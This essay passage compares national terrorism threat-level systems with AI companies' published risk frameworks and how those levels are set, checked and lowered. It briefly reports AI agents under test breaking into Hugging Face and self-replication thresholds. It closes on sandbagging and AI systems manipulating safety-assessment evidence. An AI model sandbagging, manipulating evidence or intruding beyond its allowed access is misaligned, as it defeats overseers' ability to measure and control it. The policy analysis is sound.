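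This supports Heyman's argument that warnings can reach the people who need them without a public alert, since the police acted within days without a color. But the public learned about the notice from journalists, which was one of the complaints states had made about the color code.

In HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), the security consultant Charles Sowell argued that DHS's silence was hard to justify when a smaller operation had led to a bulletin eight months earlier. He reported that the NTAS website had not been updated since February 17 because of a lapse in federal funding, but he did not accept this as an excuse and wanted DHS to update and reissue the 2025 bulletin. His complaint shows a drawback of publishing bulletins without a clear threshold. Once DHS had issued one for a kind of event, people could reasonably ask what its absence meant the next time.

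A week later, the White House held back a separate warning about Iran that the FBI, DHS and the National Counterterrorism Center had prepared for state and local police. An anonymous official told Reuters that the draft was badly written and needed a check for accuracy, according to Dawn's *White House halts security bulletin warning of Iran-related threats* (2026). That may be true, but as with the disputes of 2004, outsiders had no record that would show whether the decision was editorial or political.

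Federal warnings continued later in the year, apparently through other channels. ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026) describes a document, reviewed by its reporters, about foreign groups encouraging attacks. On November 18, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told a House committee that threats linked to Iran had increased significantly, according to Report's *US intelligence says terrorist threats from Iran have increased* (2026). Camp's *Federal Agencies Send Terror Warning Ahead of Thanksgiving Travel Week* (2026) reported an aviation warning four days later. It is not clear whether that was an NTAS notice.

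DHS has probably never issued an "elevated" or "imminent" alert. It had issued none by December 2015, every dated notice since then is a bulletin, and a first alert would have been major news. Headlines can mislead because journalists often call a bulletin an alert. Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert* (2022), for example, is about the June 2022 bulletin.

An alert that officials almost never issue should be very convincing, but nobody has seen how agencies, companies and families would respond to one. Officials would also know how much attention the first alert in the system's history would attract, which gives them a reason to choose a bulletin or a press conference instead.

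### How Britain sets and publishes its level

The British government, by contrast, kept a permanent scale. It has published its terrorism threat level since August 1, 2006, following the 2005 London bombings and criticism from a parliamentary committee that wanted more openness. It defines each of the five levels by how likely an attack is and uses a separate scale for the security response.

| Threat level | Meaning | Response level |
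|---|---|---|
| Low | An attack is highly unlikely | Normal |
| Moderate | An attack is possible, but not likely | Normal |
| Substantial | An attack is likely | Heightened |
| Severe | An attack is highly likely | Heightened |
| Critical | An attack is highly likely in the near future | Exceptional |

The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a body of intelligence analysts, sets the UK's national threat level. MI5, the domestic security service, sets a separate one for terrorism related to Northern Ireland. The analysts consider the available intelligence, what terrorists can do, what they intend and how soon they might act. They leave vulnerability to the next step, when officials and businesses combine the threat with the weaknesses of particular sites and decide how much risk to accept.

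This division avoids several of the American problems. British analysts do not have to fit probability, severity and a building's defenses into one word. A stadium manager can accept that the threat level is severe and still add little security because the stadium is already well protected. Ministers still announce the most dramatic changes, but a minister who wanted a higher level before an election would first have to persuade the analysts.

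Officials have also changed the level 18 times since August 2006, nine times up and nine times down, not counting changes on the Northern Ireland scale. The table lists the changes.

| Period | Level |
|---|---|
| August 1–10, 2006 | Severe |
| August 10–13, 2006 | Critical |
| August 2006–June 2007 | Severe |
| June 30–July 4, 2007 | Critical |
| July 2007–July 2009 | Severe |
| July 2009–January 2010 | Substantial |
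| January 2010–July 2011 | Severe |
| July 2011–August 2014 | Substantial |
| August 2014–May 2017 | Severe |
| May 23–27, 2017 | Critical |
| May–September 2017 | Severe |
| September 15–17, 2017 | Critical |
| September 2017–November 2019 | Severe |
| November 2019–November 2020 | Substantial |
| November 2020–February 2021 | Severe |
| February–November 2021 | Substantial |
| November 2021–February 2022 | Severe |
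| February 2022–April 2026 | Substantial |
| Since April 30, 2026 | Severe |

The current level is severe, which the government announced after an attack in Golders Green, London. The Northern Ireland level has been substantial since March 2024.

From August 2006 to April 2026, Britain's national threat level was substantial about 49 percent of the time and severe about 51 percent. It was critical for only 13 days, on four occasions, the longest lasting four days. British officials thus kept their highest level for short emergencies without a fixed expiry date. The rules require only regular review, much as HSPD-3 did. Britain's better record on lowering the level may have more to do with who made the decision than with any rule about dates. Analysts whose job is to revise estimates have less to lose from a downward revision than a cabinet secretary does.

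That is an inference, and Britain differs in other ways. Its authorities have dealt with more attacks and plots, which gave them more occasions to change the level and more evidence of what was normal. British officials have also faced criticism for lowering it. In May 2017, they lowered it from critical to severe five days after the Manchester Arena bombing, and a week later attackers killed eight people at London Bridge. But "severe" still meant that an attack was highly likely.

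The British scale has some of the American weaknesses. The national level has never been low or moderate, the bottom two of its five steps, and it stayed at substantial for more than four years until April 2026. At least seven of the nine increases came after an attack or the discovery of a plot, so people had often already learned of the threat from the news. The levels describe likelihood, but their definitions do not specify how large an attack has to be or, except at critical, how soon it might come. Outsiders can check the British levels more easily than the American colors, but still only roughly.

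### Australia and France

Australia still bases its threat level on the likelihood of an attack, as it did in July 2005 when it left the level unchanged after the London bombings. Its present scale, introduced in 2015, runs from "not expected" through "possible", "probable" and "expected" to "certain". The order is clear without colors, but the terms describe only likelihood, so a shopkeeper who reads "probable" has to look elsewhere for advice on what to do.

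France's Vigipirate plan is a set of security measures for the state, local authorities and companies, and the government announces which of three postures is in force. The highest, for when an attack has just happened or is about to, is meant to be temporary. The public sees measures such as soldiers at railway stations and bag checks at museums. France replaced the plan's colors with words in 2014. A station manager can learn from an announcement which measures to apply, but a traveler gets only an indirect idea of how likely an attack is. Of the United States, France and Britain, only Britain publishes separate scales for the threat and the response.

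## How published risk levels for AI models compare with the color code

The companies that build the most capable AI models also publish risk levels, and in September 2026 one of them placed a model at the top of its scale for the first time. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic and Google publish lists of capability thresholds, which are dangerous abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. These thresholds describe a model, while the color code described the threat at a given time, but in both cases a few people inside an organization make a judgment from partly secret evidence, and everyone else has to decide how far to trust it.

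### What defines a level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it brings a new kind of risk "with no ready precedent". The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas HSPD-3 gave no figures for any of its colors.

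The cybersecurity levels are defined by the tasks a model can do. A High model can run a whole attack against a reasonably well-defended target, or can find and exploit useful software flaws automatically. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. Words such as "many" and "reasonably" leave room for argument, but two teams of testers could still run a model against the same targets and compare results. No such test was possible for the color code's "elevated" level.

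Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, lists four thresholds. A model crosses one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. It crosses another if it can replace the rare experts, perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to make new weapons of this kind. The other two cover AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, and systems that can automate research. Anthropic used to assign future abilities a numbered AI Safety Level with a list of required controls. It now uses the numbers only for protections already in place, because it found fixed lists for the future "overly rigid".

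Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum capability a model would need to do so. These levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. A Google DeepMind post (2025), updated in April 2026, describes an additional set of "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. Google's wording is looser than OpenAI's. Its cyber level applies to a model that gives attackers "sufficient uplift" to cause additional harm on a severe scale, which leaves Google to judge how much help is sufficient.

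To measure how much a model helps a weapon maker, the companies compare it with a fixed baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023, and Google uses a world without generative AI. This avoids a mistake made by the color code's designers, who treated the anxious months after September 11 as the "new normal" and called them elevated. With a fixed baseline, a dangerous ability still counts as dangerous even when every company's models have it.

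### One model, different verdicts

The companies all have a threshold for automated AI research, but they draw it in different places.

| Company and threshold | What a model must do to cross it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or plausibly cause the pace of AI progress to double |
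| Google, automation level 1 | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates |

A model that could do the work of every researcher at four times the cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably miss Google's automation level. If AI doubled a company's rate of progress, the company would meet Anthropic's test of speed but fall far short of OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold over a period, for a combined gain of 9-fold. At double the pace, the gain over the same period is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. At OpenAI's fivefold pace, it would be 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold.

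In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed its own test so that the threshold would not be crossed if AI progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. For example, if a chip shortage would have cut progress to a third but AI systems made up the whole loss, AI would account for most of the progress, yet the company would remain below the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady pace gives little reason to expect. That is defensible, but a reader who learns that no model has crossed the threshold could wrongly conclude that AI does little of the research. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

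Cybersecurity is even harder to compare. OpenAI has two levels for it, Google has one, and Anthropic's list has no cyber threshold. Someone who knows that OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity therefore cannot look up the same rating for Anthropic's equivalent model. By contrast, orange had the same official name in every city under the color code, although cities disagreed about what to do in response.

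### Who decides and who checks

| Company | Who decides | Who can intervene | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive, or someone he designates, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The board, which can reverse a decision | Independent testing, if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and suitable testers are available |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy | The board and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve if the case depends heavily on what rivals are doing | Review of some reports by an outside organization with no financial interest in Anthropic |
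| Google | "The appropriate governance function" | Internal reviewers, through escalation procedures | Outside experts, as needed |

OpenAI's advisory group looks first at automated tests, using scores the company has set in advance to suggest when a threshold is near. The group can then order deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. The final finding is a judgment on all the evidence, as it was under HSPD-3. DHS never documented how it chose a color, but OpenAI promises to record the group's decisions and reasons, and its employees can ask for a summary. There should therefore be a record to examine if someone later disputes a level.

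The group is less independent than its name suggests. The chief executive or his designee appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting it. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The board's power to reverse a decision is a real check, though its members also have a duty to the organization whose products the decision affects. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) assigns this oversight to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It also says that the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers.

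Anthropic has written the most detailed rules for outside reviewers. A reviewing organization cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic, and individual reviewers cannot have close personal ties to its staff. Reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the company's risk report and have 30 days to comment publicly. The company must also show unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, and the Trust can demand a review at any time.

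However, unless the Trust asks for a review, Anthropic has to complete one only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the published version leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. An outsider is therefore least certain to see the evidence when a second opinion would matter most, which is when the company concludes that a model falls just short of the threshold. Anthropic has said that it wants to make broader review normal, and that no established organizations do this work yet.

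Google's document gives outsiders the least information, because it does not name the people or committee behind the "governance function". It does say that Google aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. In Britain, by contrast, a publicly identified body of intelligence analysts sets the terrorism level, and those analysts have no commercial interest in the result.

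A company can have commercial reasons to give its AI model either a higher or a lower risk level. A higher level can delay the product and require expensive monitoring, which gives the company a reason to choose a lower one. But a frightening label also advertises the model as powerful, and it does the company little harm if the product can still be sold. Similarly, a color-code alert might have helped or hurt the president's advisers, depending on the year. In both cases, it is easier to show that the people deciding had an interest in the result than to show that their interest changed it.

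### From High to Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI first treated a launch as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and it did so as a precaution. In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and the views of experts. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI said it had gathered more evidence and now believed that Astra met the threshold.

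OpenAI's April 2025 rule for Critical was to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It had not yet specified any, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published after the revision, pointed out. OpenAI had also said that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical, but the update had not appeared when Astra reached that level. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still described the April 2025 version.

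OpenAI therefore had to work out its response while the model was already in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on August 18, describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models that the company meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and kept many Astra tasks paused until they could move to more secure systems. Some training and testing of Astra continued where it already met the new standard.

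It is hard to tell how much of this the level caused. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI began shutting down risky work immediately afterwards, before it mentioned the Critical level. The August post gives both the break-in and the rating as reasons for slowing down. Shapiro and Cohen had a similar doubt about the red alert of August 2006. Two measures can be tied more confidently to Astra's rating. From August 7, OpenAI monitored every use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only in training and testing, and it applied its strictest security to all work on the model.

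Even so, the response was much more specific than any the color code produced. If OpenAI's automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI could give such an order because it owns the computers and employs the people, whereas DHS could never have given one to a mayor. That control also explains how OpenAI could write the missing standards in weeks when American cities had failed to write theirs in years.

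The same control has a disadvantage, because the company that must halt also writes the standard for ending the halt. OpenAI's rules require more than a written standard, since safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI's executives decide whether the safeguards do so. If a chemical plant ignored an orange alert, a government department, a governor and a police chief might at least object.

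### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic once made a stronger promise. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The May 2025 version allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or already had the required safeguards.

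On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a version that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the change as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. The main reason given in the policy is that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations alone.

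The argument has some force. Under the color code, too, an owner who paid for guards gained little if attackers could move to an unguarded building next door. But Anthropic's version also depends on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that. Anthropic still makes a strict recommendation to others, so the withdrawal did not come from a belief that the safeguards were unnecessary.

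Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. It will hold back a model that can automate research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risk better than it has. To tell whether either condition applies, Anthropic would need to know about other companies' unreleased models. It concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information", so neither promise seems likely to make it delay often.

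In April 2026 Anthropic said explicitly that it could still pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, says Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and described the decision as independent of any safety incident. OpenAI, which had kept its halting rule, also stopped training its most capable models for a time in September of that year. Anthropic's delay without a written pledge weakens the case that such a pledge was decisive, though a voluntary pause gives outsiders no commitment to hold a company to the next time.

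### Whether a level can come down

The color code's worst flaw was that its level rarely changed. The problem is different for AI models, because a finished model does not become less capable over time and may become more capable. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a minimum estimate, since users may later find better tools and methods for drawing out a model's abilities. A risk level assigned to a model therefore needs an expiration date much less than one that describes current danger.

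A level might still need to fall if testers made a mistake, or if a company rated a model High as a precaution and later learned that it was less capable than feared. OpenAI's framework explains how its advisers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but gives no procedure for moving a model back down. Every change in level that OpenAI announced for cybersecurity between February and October 2026 was upward. Anthropic and Google regularly revise their thresholds and safeguards, but they do not describe a formal way to withdraw a finding either.

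In practice, a company can get much the same result by changing the definition. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and made it a signal for more testing. The company had decided that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, was less dangerous than it had assumed, which may be correct. But a model with that ability would have triggered stronger safeguards in September 2024 and only more testing in November. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, but a reader who looked only at the verdicts would not see this one. HSPD-3's definitions were vague, but they stayed the same for nine years.

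In April 2025, OpenAI removed "low" and "medium" from its risk scale because they had no role in its safety work. DHS could have made a similar change to the color code, since green and blue had no role in homeland security, but it kept both colors until the system ended in 2011.

Safeguards can also weaken while the level stays the same. OpenAI may relax its requirements if it confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google may take into account what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. The reasoning is that criminals will use the unprotected model anyway, so protecting another one achieves little. But if every company reasons this way, protection could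 fall to just above the least careful developer's.

When risk levels only move upward, models accumulate at the top one. On October 27, eight weeks after Astra became OpenAI's first Critical model, the company released GPT-6.1 Terra to all its paying Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. Help Net Security reports that Terra also meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and keeps the protections OpenAI built for Astra. Terra costs $1 per million input tokens (chunks of text the model reads), half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI gives copying details from invoices into accounting software as an example of a suitable job for it.

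The rating may be right. A cheap model with dangerous abilities is arguably more worrying than an expensive one, because more people can afford to use it heavily. But if most new models soon carry the same rating, it will no longer distinguish one release from another, just as airline passengers learned nothing from orange after 2006. OpenAI could respond by adding a higher level. In March 2025 Anthropic committed to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards, but its current policy does not repeat that commitment.

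### The case for acting before the evidence is complete

Companies have a good argument for raising a level before they are sure a model has reached it. Safeguards take time to build, and it is easier to show through testing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Google therefore sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that a warning comes before its next full assessment. In August, OpenAI added that openness with the public and security specialists was important, and that both could use the notice to prepare.

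Stronger safeguards can be worth paying for even when a model has probably not crossed a risk threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance a model has crossed a cyber threshold. If it has, releasing it without extra protection carries a 1 percent chance of an attack that does $200 billion in damage. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.01 × $200 billion, or $200 million. If stronger safeguards would halve that loss, they are worth up to $100 million.

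In the same example, a company that expected to bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits or lost customers, might refuse to spend $50 million on the safeguards. They would be worth $100 million to the public but only $10 million to the company. The owner of a chemical plant under an orange alert faced the same difference between private and public losses.

Skeptics can object that "cannot rule out" is too easy a standard to meet. They can argue that as models improve, tests will always fail to exclude some ability, and that people will learn to ignore a company that announces every doubt. Anthropic has had the first of these problems. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force for automating research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult"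 and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

Anthropic responded by separating the precaution from the decision about the risk level. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the new model had crossed the threshold. This let it take the danger seriously without announcing a level it did not believe was accurate. Shapiro and Cohen wanted something similar for the color code, with cheap steps taken early and stronger evidence required for expensive ones.

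The Astra case also partly addresses the worry about crying wolf. When DHS raised the color and nothing happened, nobody could say whether the threat had been real. OpenAI was unsure about Astra for 25 days, until further tests settled the question. A company can find out whether it raised a level too early, so it could publish how often its precautionary ratings proved correct. That would give outsiders a figure that mayors lacked under the color code, although it would come from the company's own tests.

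AI companies face a weaker form of the paradox of the successful alert. If safeguards stop every serious misuse, customers may think the safeguards were unnecessary. But a company can hire people to attack its safeguards and count how often the attacks succeed. DHS could not test its alerts against al Qaeda this way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all include such tests in their plans.

### What a level tells the public

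A risk level triggers work inside the company that assigns it but is only an advisory for everyone else. A hospital's security manager who learns that a model can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems might install updates faster or test her backups, which is more than most families could do with an orange alert. But she does not learn which software is vulnerable, or whether likely attackers can use the model without its safeguards.

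The word also describes the wrong quantity for many of her purposes. High and Critical refer to what a model could do without safeguards, while her risk depends on the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI assesses this separately in a report on safeguards. The division is sensible and resembles the British practice of separating the terrorist threat from the weaknesses of a particular building. But a well-guarded Critical model could be safer for the hospital than a badly guarded High one, and someone who knew only the labels would then choose the wrong one. The vocabulary may add to the confusion, since "critical" is also the top level of the British terrorism scale.

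The companies' levels can't be added up to show how dangerous AI is at present, because each company rates its own models. A stolen model, or one from a developer that publishes no levels, could matter more than all the rated ones. The color code was vague, but it was meant to describe the danger to the country as a whole.

### Proposals for a common scale

The closest recent proposal to a shared scale came from OpenAI. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer could reliably monitor what its model was doing.

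OpenAI suggested using perplexity, along with other tests, to set common benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A language model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Two people could calculate the same perplexity from the same data, but they could not calculate the color code's "elevated" level this way.

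Perplexity would still be hard to use. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are difficult to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. They are probably difficult to compare partly because companies divide text into different pieces. If a model gives a probability of one in four to each half of a word, its perplexity is 4 measured in half-words but 16 measured in whole words, because 1/4 × 1/4 is 1/16, although its predictions are identical. OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but the values come from its own internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Because perplexity measures general ability, a model could also predict text extremely well and be harmless, or have a middling score and be very good at breaking into computers.

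The proposal is for developers and would not give the public a risk level to read. It also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play. OpenAI wants a common standard because, as Anthropic also argued in February, a company that takes more care than its rivals loses ground to them. OpenAI cited its own pause in September as an example. It therefore has an interest in holding its competitors to the same caution, but that does not make the standard a bad idea.

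Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must formally argue that their systems are safe, and whether each argument is good enough. National regulators could do this under rules that countries try to harmonize, and auditors or standards bodies could begin sooner on a voluntary basis. Developers would then no longer judge their own models, which would bring AI closer to the British arrangement than to the American one. GovAI notes that voluntary company frameworks of this kind have already served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act.

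Any common scale would rely on tests, and the greatest advantage that AI levels have over the color code is that developers can test a model before they release it. That advantage may shrink because a sufficiently capable model might respond to a test, much as al Qaeda could respond to an alert. The abilities OpenAI studies include "sandbagging," in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI plans to find tests that defeat the behavior or else assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. Anthropic warns that at the threshold for automated research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and developers would then have to consider whether the systems had manipulated the evidence.
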